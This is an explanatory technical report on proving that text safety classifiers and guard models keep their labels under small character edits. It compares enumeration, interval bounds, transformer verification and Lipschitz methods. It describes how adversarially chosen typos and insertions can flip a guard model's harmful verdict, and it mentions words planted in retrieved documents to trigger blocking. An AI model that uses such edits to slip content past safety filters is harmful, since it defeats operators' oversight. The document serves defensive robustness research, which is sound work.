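# Certifying text safety classifiers against small character-level edits

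## What a certificate promises, and for which texts

A text safety classifier is a program that labels text harmful or safe. Companies use one to check a user's prompt before a chatbot answers, and often another to check the reply. A classifier that is itself a language model, or works beside one, is usually called a guard model. A robustness certificate for a text safety classifier is a mathematical proof that no combination of small edits, up to a stated number, can change the label. Most early work on certificates dealt with image classifiers, where each pixel is a number that can change by an arbitrarily small amount. Much of the difficulty of certifying text arises because letters can't change gradually and edits can change the text's length.

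### From text to label

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), from Meta, is an early and influential guard model. It is a language model trained to read a written policy and a conversation, then answer "safe" or "unsafe". The classifier's score is the probability that the model gives to that word as its first token, and a threshold turns the score into a label. (A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model handles as a single unit.)

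Whoever runs the system chooses the threshold. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt once its unsafe score reaches 0.43, and has an alternative setting of 0.35 for operators who want to catch more unsafe prompts. A prompt that scores 0.40 is refused only at the lower setting. Other guards have more elaborate rules. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard that scores a chatbot's reply token by token as it appears, and flags it when one token's probability of harm reaches 0.975 or when two in a row reach 0.70. The guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has a middle verdict, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in its strict mode and as safe in its loose mode. A certificate has to cover every step from the text to the score to the label, so if the operator moves the threshold, the old certificates no longer apply.

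Misspellings matter because the writer of a harmful message controls its spelling, and a human or chatbot can usually still understand it. Even random typos can weaken a classifier. In *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) added between one and twenty to each Polish text, and Llama Guard 3's F1 score, which combines missed harms and false alarms, fell from 0.840 to 0.753. Typos chosen by an attacker are a separate problem. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that sort short user requests, random typos and similar noise lowered one model's accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 points on average, but a few well-chosen typos flipped decisions that another model had made with high confidence. So neither a high confidence score nor good accuracy on text with random typos is evidence that a label is stable.

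### Counting edits

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, measures the size of a change to a text. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the original text into the changed one.

To find the edit distance between *stable* and *tables*, we start by comparing their first letters. If they match, we drop both and compare the next pair. If they differ, we count one edit, try a deletion, an insertion and a substitution, and keep whichever leads to the lowest total. Here *s* and *t* differ. Deleting the *s* is one edit and leaves *table* to compare with *tables*. The next five letters match, and inserting the final *s* is a second edit, so the distance is two. A single edit would not be enough because the words have the same length, so it would have to be a substitution, which changes only one position, and the words differ in all six.

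That count of six disagreeing positions is the Hamming distance, which allows only substitutions and is defined only for texts of equal length. It is a poor measure of tampering because shifting a word by one letter makes nearly every position disagree, which is why it gives six here rather than two. If someone types one extra character at the start of a message, the new text has no Hamming distance from the old one, so no Hamming certificate covers it, however large the radius. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point for words, noting that inserting a single word voids a certificate that covers only substitutions. *CluCERT* (2025) still counts its radius in Hamming distance over tokens, so its numbers are not directly comparable with radii in edit distance.

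Edit distance counts a swap of two neighbouring letters as two edits, even though typing *from* for *form* is a single mistake.

### The certificate

Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to a text x, and d(x, x′) for the edit distance between x and another text x′. A certificate of radius r for the text x is a proof that

f(x′) = f(x) for every text x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r.

A certificate covers every edited version of a text within its radius, including typos, nonsense, and the output of attack programs that nobody has written yet. It applies only to that text, so the same guard model may have a certificate of radius 5 for one message and none for the next.

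One example will serve throughout. A guard model flags a message of 70 words, or 400 characters including spaces. If the message has a certificate of radius 2 in characters, the sender can add, remove or replace up to two characters anywhere in it and the guard will still flag it. This guarantee is modest, since two characters are half a percent of the text, but tens of thousands of different texts lie within even one edit of the message.

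The guard sees only the message that arrives, which the sender may already have edited, and the operator wants to know whether those edits changed the label. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) explain in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* why a certificate on the received text answers this. If the sender made at most two edits, the original lies within two edits of the received message, so a certificate of radius 2 on the received message guarantees that both have the same label. This argument relies on edit distance being the same in both directions, which, as *AdaptDel* (2025) notes, is no longer true when only insertions or only deletions are counted. To protect against an attacker who inserts characters, the operator must therefore certify the received text against deletions, since deleting the inserted characters recovers the original.

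The certified radius of a text is the largest r for which a given method can prove the statement. A better method may find a larger radius for the same text and classifier. To judge a classifier over a test set, researchers use certified accuracy (or verified accuracy), the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which the method proves stability at radius r. For example, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, report on a classifier that sorts news items by topic and labels 74.80% of them correctly. Its certified accuracy is 38.80% at one character edit and 13.93% at two.

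### Stable is not the same as correct

The formula does not include the correct label. If a guard model labels a harmful message safe, and the message has a certified radius of 5, the proof guarantees that the guard will still label it safe after any five edits.

Sometimes a small edit should change the label. "The water is now safe to drink" and "The water is not safe to drink" differ by one character, and a classifier that must catch dangerous advice may need to label them differently. A certificate of radius 1 on either sentence guarantees that both get the same label. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "He likes cat" and "He hates cat", which differ by one word. If a sentiment classifier has a one-word certificate on either sentence, it must mislabel at least one of them. When a classifier mislabels a text, a certificate also means that no edit within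 the certified radius can correct the label. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) measures how often a guard's label flips when retrieved documents are added to its input, and has to separate flips from right to wrong from flips from wrong to right, because the overall rate counts both.

A classifier that gives every text the same label is perfectly stable but useless, and training for stability can push a classifier towards this. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained their classifier on film-review sentences and penalised it for reacting strongly to edits. With no penalty, one version labelled 89.0% of the sentences correctly, but the method could certify none of them. With the heaviest penalty, certified accuracy at one edit rose to 55.7%, but plain accuracy fell to 56.2%, about what a classifier would score by always giving the same label. Certified accuracy should therefore always be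 reported with plain accuracy.

### Proof against attack

A method is sound if it never certifies a text when some edit within the radius can change the classifier's label, so a sound method's certificate is a proof. A method is complete if it certifies every text whose label no such edit can change. Most practical methods are incomplete, so when one fails to certify a text, the text may be fragile or the method may be too coarse to prove it robust.

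Instead of proving that a text is stable, one can attack the classifier and see whether its output changes. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that this procedure is complete but not sound. Every stable text passes, but a fragile text also passes if the search misses the edits that would change the output. Defences that relied on such tests have a poor record. Huang and colleagues note in their RS-Del paper that, of nine defence papers accepted for a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, attackers had broken six before the conference took place.

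Surviving attacks therefore sets only an upper limit on robustness. Certified accuracy sets a lower limit, and the truth lies somewhere between, an arrangement that Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, state as an inequality. For the news classifier the figures, in percent of test items, are these:

| | One character edit | Two character edits |
|---|---|---|
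| Correct and survives the attack | 62.20 | 46.47 |
| Correct and stable, by trying every edit | 62.07 | too slow to run |
| Correct and certified | 38.80 | 13.93 |

At one edit, the attack missed a flip in only about one item per thousand. The certificate was looser, since about 23 in every hundred items are stable but the method cannot prove it. At two edits, the true share of stable items is unknown and could lie anywhere in a range of more than 32 percentage points. The attack may also be reliable at two edits, but that is an extrapolation from its performance at one edit, not a guarantee.

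A method that is both sound and complete has to answer the exact question, which is NP-complete for common kinds of neural network. In the worst case, the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the network. Incomplete methods are faster because they check a simpler and larger set of possibilities than the edits can really produce. If the larger set contains no flip, the proof is still valid, because that set includes everything the edits can produce.

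Soundness is also limited because the proof normally assumes exact arithmetic, while the deployed network runs on hardware that rounds. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluates to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results. These networks were deliberately malicious, so the finding is mainly a warning about models from untrusted sources. But it also means that a certificate applies to a particular implementation of a set of weights.

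### Unit, certainty and direction

A certificate's radius is a number of edits, and whoever certifies the classifier chooses whether to count them in characters, tokens or words. CERT-ED counts word edits by default, even if the classifier itself splits text into different units. For the 400-character message, a radius of one word covers any change inside any one of the 70 words, including its replacement by a much longer word, while a radius of one character covers only a single character edit. A character edit inside a word changes one word, but deleting a space fuses two words into one, which counts as two word edits (one deletion and one replacement). A single character edit never amounts to more than two word edits, so a certificate for six word edits also covers any three character edits. Tokens are less convenient, because one changed character can alter how the text divides into them.

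Proofs also differ in how certain they are. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) separates deterministic certificates, which follow from bounds on the network's calculations, from probabilistic ones, which come from randomized smoothing, a vote over many randomly altered copies of the input. A probabilistic certificate holds with a chosen probability, 95% in the CERT-ED experiments. The remaining 5% allows for an unlucky draw of random copies and does not mean that 5% of edits get through. Among 1,000 messages certified this way, at most 50 certificates should be wrong on average, and using more copies can lower that number.

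Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a weaker guarantee that needs much less computation. They bound the share of all future inputs on which their check approves a label that an edit has flipped. In an experiment on photographs, this cut the certification step from 1,950 runs of the model per image to one. But the bound is an average over the whole stream and does not guarantee anything for a single input or class, which is a serious weakness for a safety classifier. If one message in a hundred is harmful and the permitted share is 5%, edits could flip the label of every harmful message to safe, and the check could approve all of those labels without exceeding the bound.

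Finally, a certificate may protect both labels or only "harmful". *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) guarantees only that harmful prompts stay flagged, on the grounds that a user has little to gain from making an innocent request look dangerous. This is convincing when the person who edits the text also sends it, but less so when a chatbot reads web pages or documents in which a stranger could plant words to get the user's request blocked. RS-Del takes a middle course, with adjustable thresholds that give larger radii to the malicious class and smaller ones to the benign class. A one-sided certificate is easier to obtain than a two-sided one, and it is all the operator needs for the flagged message of 400 characters. But a guard that flags every text satisfies it at any radius, so the certificate is of little use without the false alarm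 rate on ordinary messages.

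## Trying every edit, and bounding them all at once with intervals

The most direct way to certify the flagged 400-character message is to enumerate every text within the radius and run the guard model on each one. If the model flags them all, the message is certified. Enumeration is sound and complete, and it works on any classifier because it needs only the labels. Its drawback is the number of texts to check.

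### How many texts there are

Suppose the sender can type 100 different symbols. A substitution puts one of the 99 other symbols at one of the 400 positions, which gives 39,600 texts. Deletions give up to 400 texts, with slightly fewer if the message has doubled letters, because removing either *l* from *all* leaves the same text. An insertion puts any of the 100 symbols into any of the 401 gaps, which gives 40,100 combinations, but typing an extra *l* just before an *l* has the same result as typing it just after. There is one such duplicate for each character of the message, so insertions give 39,700 distinct texts. The total at one edit is up to 79,700.

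A second edit can turn each of these texts into about 79,700 others. Most pairs of edits give the same text in either order, so we halve the product of the two counts and get about three billion texts. A guard that processes 1,000 texts a second would need 80 seconds to certify the message at radius 1, more than five weeks at radius 2, and about 2,700 years at radius 3.

Enumeration can handle more edits per text if the rules allow fewer options for each edit. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019, a different team from the one behind RS-Del) allowed only substitutions and gave each character a single alternative, a neighbouring key on an American keyboard. Each of its film-review sentences then required checking at most 206 texts for one edit, 21,116 for two and about 1.4 million for three.

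Those checks also showed that a weak attack can make a classifier look much more robust than it is. The team trained one classifier on typos chosen by HotFlip, an attack program. With up to three typos per sentence, the classifier was right on 74.9% of sentences when HotFlip attacked it. Enumeration showed that it was right under every permitted combination of typos on only 25.8%. In one case that HotFlip missed, changing *seen* to *sern* in "you've seen them a million times" turned a negative label positive. The attack on the news classifier in the previous section gave a far more accurate estimate of robustness, but confirming that required an exhaustive check.

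### Carrying intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation handles all the edited texts together instead of checking them one by one. A neural network first replaces each character, token or word with a fixed list of numbers, called its embedding. The method sets a lower and an upper limit on each of these numbers, wide enough to cover every edited text, and then calculates limits for every later number in the network. The region within the limits is called a box, and with two numbers it is a rectangle. The calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, however many texts the box contains.

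Two rules are enough for a simple network. A linear layer computes weighted sums of its inputs. To find the largest value a sum can take, we use the upper limit of every input that has a positive weight and the lower limit of every input that has a negative one. For the smallest value we do the reverse. If l and u are the lists of lower and upper limits, W⁺ and W⁻ the positive and negative weights, and b the constants that the layer adds, then

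lower limit = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper limit = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

The second rule is for ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Its output never falls when its input rises, so we apply ReLU to each limit separately.

At the end of the network, we bound the margin, which is the score for "harmful" minus the score for "safe". If the lower bound is above zero, the classifier still labels every text in the box harmful.

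A toy network has two inputs, x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 1. Its two neurons are a = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3), and its margin is a − 2b.

| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 4 − 1 = 3 | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 3 | 2 + 0 − 3 = −1 | 3 + 1 − 3 = 1 |
| a, after ReLU | 3 | 6 |
| b, after ReLU | 0 | 1 |
| Margin, a − 2b | 3 − 2 = 1 | 6 − 0 = 6 |

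The interval bound on the margin is 1, so the label is stable over the whole box. The true margin never drops below 3. The interval bound is lower because it combines the lowest a, which needs x₁ = 2, with the highest b, which needs x₁ = 3, and x₁ can't be both. If the operator raises the threshold for flagging so that every margin falls by 1.5, the interval bound becomes −0.5 and the method can't certify the label, although the true margin is still at least 1.5.

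The same loss happens at every layer. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) also write the linear rule in terms of interval widths. Half the width of an output interval is the sum of the half-widths of the inputs, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Because the rule uses absolute values, variations in two neurons that depend on the same input can't cancel in the bound, even where they would in the real network.

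### The first certificates for text

Interval bound propagation came from work on images, where the natural choice is an interval that lets each pixel vary slightly. Jia's and Huang's papers brought it to text in the same year.

Jia and colleagues considered an attacker who may replace every word of a text at once, choosing each replacement from up to eight words of similar meaning. One film review had 10²⁷¹ variants under this rule. For each word, the method computes the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the word and its substitutes. Using a box for every word suits this threat well because the attacker can change all the words together.

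The team considered making the classifier treat similar words as identical, which might give the same guarantee with less computation. They found that this would group words with opposite meanings, because each word in a chain can be similar to the next even when the first and last are not. Out of a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 would have ended up in a single class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

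With ordinary training, intervals certified 0.1% of film reviews for a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the text. The team then trained the network to reduce both its usual error and the worst error that the intervals allowed, gradually widening the input intervals from zero to full size. Certified accuracy rose to 74.2%. A search for edits that broke the same network left its accuracy at 75.0%, so a perfect proof method could have certified at most 0.8 percentage points more. However, accuracy on unedited reviews fell from 89% to 81%, and training took two to four times as long. A recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, reached only 63.0% certified accuracy, and the team suspected that its long chain of calculations had widened the intervals. On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the best certified accuracy was 72.7%.

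Huang and colleagues also certified synonym swaps, but their experiments on neighbouring-key typos are closer to the problem of this report. Their attacker can make only a few edits, but a box around the embeddings can't represent that limit. If any one character may change, the box allows all of them to change at once. They therefore treated each text as a point and used a tighter shape, the smallest convex one that contains the original text x and every text with one edit. To allow two edits, they stretched this shape to twice its size, away from x. The stretched shape covers every pair of edits at different positions. If one edit moves the embeddings by s and another by t, the text with both edits is at x + s + t, the midpoint between the corners x + 2s and x + 2t. The method runs the corners through the first layer, records the smallest and largest value of each output, and uses ordinary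 intervals from there on.

The next table gives their results on film-review sentences with up to three typos, as percentages of test sentences. The networks took characters as input and had a single convolutional layer.

| Training | Correct with no edits | Correct under HotFlip | Correct under every permitted edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| With random typos | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
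| With HotFlip typos | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| With interval bounds | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

The last column comes from enumeration. For the interval-trained network, the intervals certified a comparable share with a tiny fraction of the computation. On news items, with up to two typos allowed, that network classified 87.6% of the originals correctly and 87.1% correctly under every permitted edit.

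These are good numbers, but they depend on the special training. Both teams found the intervals far too wide to be much use for networks trained in the ordinary way, so an operator can't add this kind of certificate to a finished guard model.

Later, *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaced intervals with a vote over the model's predictions on copies of the text with random synonym swaps. This method needs only the model's outputs, so it could certify BERT, a much larger pretrained language model. Other researchers kept using bounds and tried to make them tight enough for bigger networks. New methods for synonym swaps are still appearing, such as *S-GBT* (2026).

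### Free character edits

A real sender can type any symbol anywhere and can also add or remove characters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that interval bounds on the embeddings fail in two ways under these edits.

The first problem is that the box is too large. Any of the 100 symbols may appear at any position, so the limits at each position must cover the embeddings of all 100, even when the budget is a single substitution. The box for the 400-character message therefore contains all 10⁸⁰⁰ possible texts of that length, although one substitution can reach only 39,600 of them. To earn a certificate, the guard would have to give every text in the box the same label, regardless of content.

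Intervals also fail because a box has a fixed number of dimensions, while insertions and deletions change the length of the text. Padding every text to a standard length would not help. Inserting one character at the start shifts all the others by one place, and the new character can be any symbol in any place, so the limits would again have to cover everything.

Drawing the box later solves both problems. In the version that Abad Rocamora and colleagues built for free edits, every text within one edit goes separately through the early layers before the box is drawn. The last of these is the pooling layer, which adds up the numbers from all positions into one list. This list has the same length whether the text has 399 characters or 401, so the method can handle insertions and deletions. The box is also much smaller, because substituting one character changes the output of a ten-character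 filter at no more than ten positions, and the contributions from the rest of the message stay the same. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe the 2019 method for neighbouring keys as working the same way, although its equations put the box slightly earlier, after the first layer.

But this brings back the counting problem, because every text within one edit needs its own run through the early layers. With neighbouring keys, that meant at most 206 runs for a film-review sentence and 722 for a news item. Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed all single edits, which required up to 33,742 and 85,686 runs. Their networks had only one convolutional layer, so the early layers were nearly the whole network, and the method took slightly longer than enumeration while certifying fewer texts. This made training with interval bounds infeasible. They also could not stretch the shape to cover two edits,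 because stretching requires the effects of separate edits to add up, and they don't when an insertion shifts the rest of the text.

Intervals have no advantage over trying every edit when character edits are unrestricted. They are useful when the permitted edits are few and do not change the text's length.

### Bounds for transformers

The architecture of guard models that are language models adds a further difficulty. Nearly all are transformers, stacks of layers in which a step called attention mixes information between positions. Each position has three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. Attention multiplies the query from one position with the keys from all positions to get scores. A function called softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the position receives the weighted average of all the values.

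In a linear layer the weights are fixed and only the inputs vary, but attention multiplies quantities that both vary. A change to one word also reaches every position within a single attention layer. Jia and colleagues had already worked out interval rules for these steps. The minimum and maximum of a product are among the four products of the factors' limits, and a softmax weight is largest when its own score is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits. The rules are sound, but their intervals widen very quickly.

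Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, produced the first method designed for this architecture. They replace each fixed limit with a linear function of the embeddings, so that a shared input can cancel. The toy network shows the gain. Its first neuron equals 2x₁ − x₂ throughout the box. The second applies ReLU to z = x₁ + x₂ − 3, which runs from −1 to 1, and over that range the straight line (z + 1)/2 is never below ReLU. Putting the line in place of b gives

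margin ≥ 2x₁ − x₂ − (x₁ + x₂ − 2) = x₁ − 2x₂ + 2,

and the smallest value of this over the box is 2. Plain intervals gave 1 and the truth is 3. At the higher threshold, where the intervals failed, the linear bound still certifies the label.

Products need a similar trick. Let q be a number from a query and k one from a key, each with a known minimum and maximum. Neither can be below its minimum, so (q − q_min)(k − k_min) is at least zero. Multiplying out gives a linear lower bound:

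qk ≥ k_min·q + q_min·k − q_min·k_min.

The error of this bound is exactly (q − q_min)(k − k_min), which can be as large as the product of the two ranges' widths. If both ranges double in width, the worst error quadruples. This is the main reason bounds loosen with depth, since each layer's errors widen the ranges that go into the next layer and so make that layer's errors larger.

Shi and colleagues certify a ball of radius ε around the embedding of one word, or of each of two words. The label stays the same for every replacement word whose embedding lies within ε of the original. They tested transformers with up to three layers and an internal width of 256, which they trained from scratch on short reviews. The table shows the average radius for one changed word, measured in straight-line distance over ten Yelp test reviews. The last column gives the distance to the nearest word that changes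 the label, which the team found by trying the whole vocabulary.

| Layers | Certified by plain intervals | Certified by linear bounds | Nearest word that flips the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

With plain intervals, the radius shrinks by a factor of hundreds or more for each added layer. Linear bounds do much better, but their radius also shrinks by most of its size by the third layer. The values in the last column hardly change, which suggests that the deeper networks are no more fragile and that the method is losing precision. To get even these results, the team simplified the networks' normalisation step to make the networks easier to bound. They left out BERT because they considered it too hard to certify tightly.

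Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues replaced boxes with zonotopes in *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (2021). A zonotope is a centre point plus movement along fixed directions, each by an amount between −1 and 1. In the toy network, x₁ becomes 2.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ becomes 0.5 + 0.5e₂, so the first neuron is 4.5 + e₁ − 0.5e₂. If a later layer subtracts something that also contains e₁, the e₁ terms cancel as they should. The certified radii were on average 28 times larger than those of the best earlier method. The method could also certify long sequences in which every word may change to any of its synonyms, where enumeration would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. More directions make the shape more accurate but slower to handle. In practice, verifiers discard some of them along the way, according to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021).

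More recent work tightens the product bound itself. The formula above is exact when q or k is at its minimum and worst when both are at their maximum. A second formula, built from the maxima, is exact when q or k is at its maximum and worst when both are at their minimum. If both numbers run from 1 to 3, then at q = k = 3 the true product is 9, and the first formula gives 5 while the second gives 9. At q = k = 1 the true product is 1, and they give 1 and −3. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, point out that any blend of the two is also a valid bound. An optimiser then adjusts the blend for each product until the margin's lower limit rises above zero. This made little difference in networks with one layer. With six layers, the certified radius was up to 3.6 times that of Shi and colleagues, and with TinyBERT,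 a compact pretrained model of four layers, up to about 2.7 times. The comparison was with the linear bounds of 2020, not with zonotopes, so the factors of 3.6 and 28 do not show which method is better.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which certifies statements about the role of individual attention heads, shows where bounds lose precision in a transformer. It uses relatives of zonotopes, which pass through linear maps exactly but loosen somewhat at each softmax, normalisation and activation function. The problem is still open, and new papers continue to address it, including *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026).

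*A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) points out that a ball around an embedding can represent only the substitution of one word for another. None of the embedding-ball certificates would therefore cover the flagged message, however tight the bound, once its sender typed an extra space in the middle of a word. In 2024, the one technique that could handle insertions, deletions and swaps in any combination worked only on recurrent networks. The size of guard models is a lesser obstacle, but the largest networks in the 2026 experiments of Liu and colleagues had six layers, with one word allowed to vary, whereas a guard model built on a current language model has dozens of layers.

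## Bounding how much one edit can move the score

Enumeration and intervals both start from the set of edited texts, so they take a lot of computation when characters can be edited freely. A Lipschitz bound doesn't need that set. It is a single upper limit, for the whole classifier, on how far one edit to any text can move the margin between "harmful" and "safe".

Call this limit G, and let g be the margin of the message to be certified. An attacker who makes k edits makes them one at a time, and each moves the margin by at most G, so the final margin is at least g − kG. The certified radius is therefore g/G rounded down, which mathematicians write as floor(g/G). (If g is an exact multiple of G, the last edit could bring the margin to exactly zero, so a careful operator would count one edit fewer.)

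Suppose the guard gives the 400-character message a margin of 9.4, and G is 3.6. Then 9.4/3.6 is about 2.6, so the radius is 2. After two edits the margin is still at least 2.2, but a third could take it as low as −1.4. The calculation needs one run of the guard, whereas enumeration at radius 2 needed more than five weeks. If the operator raises the threshold so that every margin falls by 3, G stays the same and the radius drops to 1.

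The smallest valid G is the classifier's Lipschitz constant. It is hard to compute exactly for a neural network, so researchers usually compute an upper bound layer by layer. If one layer can at most double the difference between two inputs and the next can at most triple it, the two together can multiply it by at most six. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves this product rule for any chain of functions. The resulting bound is valid but usually much too large, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) warn in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*. The product assumes that every layer stretches the difference by its maximum, but the inputs that one layer stretches most need not produce the differences that the next layer stretches most.

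### A distance that works inside the network

The product rule requires a distance before and after every layer. For images this is easy, because each layer turns one list of numbers into another of fixed length. For text, the distance between inputs is the edit distance between two strings, but after the embedding each position holds a list of decimals. Edit distance would count a change of 0.001 in one decimal the same as replacing the whole list, and straight-line distance can't compare sequences of different lengths.

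Abad Rocamora and colleagues solved this in their method, LipsLev, with a measure called the ERP distance (edit distance with real penalty). To compute it, we line up the two sequences, putting a zero wherever one has a gap, and add up the differences between the paired entries. The distance is the smallest total that any alignment gives. For example, if each entry is a single number and the sequences are 3, 1, 2 and 3, 2, pairing them from the left gives 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, but leaving a gap opposite the 1 gives 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, so the distance is 1. If each character is instead a list with a 1 in its own place and zeros elsewhere, and we measure the difference between two lists by their largest difference in any one place, the ERP distance equals the edit distance.

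LipsLev applies to convolutional networks that read characters, add up the outputs from all positions and compute a score for each label. Its bound has a factor for each layer:

- For the embedding, the factor is the largest change that one edit can cause. An insertion or deletion costs the length of that character's embedding, and a substitution costs the distance between two embeddings, so the factor is the larger of the longest embedding and the widest gap between two.
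- A convolution of width q has a separate table of weights for each of its q positions. As it slides along the text, every input meets each table once. The factor is the sum, over the q tables, of the most that each can stretch an input.
- ReLU and the adding-up step do not increase the distance, so their factor is 1.
- For the last layer, the factor is the size of the difference between the weights of the two labels.

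The value of 3.6 could be the product of three factors. If the longest embedding has length 0.9 and the widest gap between two embeddings is 1.2, the first factor is the larger of the two, 1.2. If the filter's three positions stretch an input by at most 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, the second factor is their sum, 1.5. If the last layer contributes a factor of 2, the product is 1.2 × 1.5 × 2 = 3.6.

The convolution rule is correct for substitutions, but it fails for insertions and deletions. An inserted character shifts the rest of the text by one place, so every filter window that spans the insertion pairs some of the old characters with different weights. The published proof doesn't account for this because it uses the best alignment for each position of the filter separately, while the ERP distance allows only one alignment for all of them.

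A small network breaks the bound. It gives two characters the embeddings 0.5 and −0.5 and applies one filter of width 12 with weights 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, followed by ReLU and a sum. The embedding factor is 1 and the filter factor is 12, so one edit should move the sum by at most 12. But in a long text that alternates the two characters, inserting a second copy of one next to it in the middle lowers the sum by 15. Counting every window that an insertion disturbs repairs the rule but makes the constant larger. For a single layer with filters of width 10 and equal weights, the repaired constant is 3.5 times the published one, and a margin large enough for seven edits under the published formula would cover only two insertions.

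LipsLev's certificates are therefore proofs against substitutions only. The same limit applies to the certified accuracies given earlier for the news classifier. The published experiments show no false certificates, since LipsLev never certifies a larger share of texts than enumeration finds stable, but comparing the shares alone can't rule them out.

### Training for a small constant

In the earlier figures for film-review sentences (SST-2), no sentence could be certified after ordinary training because the constant was too large. It was 2,850, so a sentence would have needed a margin of at least 2,850 for a certified radius of 1. A version that measures the size of a vector differently had a constant of 129 and classified 87.2% of the held-out sentences correctly, but no sentence had a margin that large either.

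Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by that layer's own factor, so the constant of the whole network is at most 1. The certified radius is then the margin, rounded down. It is sometimes slightly larger because they also compute a tighter embedding factor for the characters in the particular text.

The division has to be in place throughout training. Dividing the scores of a finished network would leave the radius unchanged. In the example, the margin would fall from 9.4 to 2.6 and the constant from 3.6 to 1, so the radius would still be 2. An ordinary network can raise its margins by making its weights larger, but this also raises the constant. Dividing during training cancels that gain, so the network has to learn features that separate the labels widely for each edit an attacker would need. After training, the operator can fold the divisions into the weights,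 so the network runs as fast as before.

Dividing the layers lowers accuracy. On the same held-out SST-2 sentences, the network with divided layers classified 66.6% correctly, and LipsLev certified 7.2% at one edit. The main experiments used a much higher learning rate and did somewhat better.

### What the experiments found

The main experiments used networks with a single convolutional layer on four tasks: news topics (AG-News), film-review sentences (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDB) and articles labelled reliable or unreliable (Fake-News). The team trained three versions of each network, each using a different measure of vector size. The table shows the version for which LipsLev certified the most texts at one edit. Figures are percentages of test texts, averaged over three training runs. Each task used up to 1,000 test texts, except Fake-News, which used only 50 because some methods were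 slow.

| | Correct with no edits | Stable at one edit, by enumeration | Certified by intervals, one edit | Certified by LipsLev, one edit | Certified by LipsLev, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80 | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 | 13.93 |
| SST-2 | 69.69 | 45.22 | 19.00 | 18.69 | 1.83 |
| IMDB | 74.57 | 67.43 | 61.50 | 31.37 | 5.90 |
| Fake-News | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 91.33 | 75.33 |

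The figures for enumeration and intervals cover insertions and deletions as well as substitutions, and the flaw in the convolution rule does not affect them.

Three losses separate an ordinary classifier's accuracy from the results in the LipsLev columns, and each can be estimated for SST-2. The same kind of network with ordinary training labelled 86.1% of the held-out sentences correctly, against 69.69% of the test sentences here, so training for a small constant lowered accuracy by roughly 16 percentage points. Another 24 points are sentences that the network gets right but that some single edit flips. The remaining 27 points, between 45.22% and 18.69%, are sentences that no single edit flips but for which the bound is too loose to prove this. A better proof method could recover only these 27 points, and the rest would need a better classifier.

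Whether LipsLev or the interval method is tighter depends on the dataset and the network. LipsLev certified more news items, but the intervals certified nearly twice as many IMDB reviews. LipsLev looks better in the table's SST-2 results than it does on another version of that network, where the intervals certified 33.94% and LipsLev 14.68%.

LipsLev is much faster than the other two methods. It took an average of 0.014 seconds per Fake-News article, against 979 seconds for enumeration and 990 for intervals. The paper reports a speedup of four to seven orders of magnitude, but its timings show LipsLev running about 900 to 165,000 times faster, which is three to five orders of magnitude. LipsLev is also the only one of the three methods that gave any result at two edits. The team also ran it on 1,000 Fake-News articles with up to ten edits. It certified 88.93% at one edit, 24.13% at five and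 4.27% at ten.

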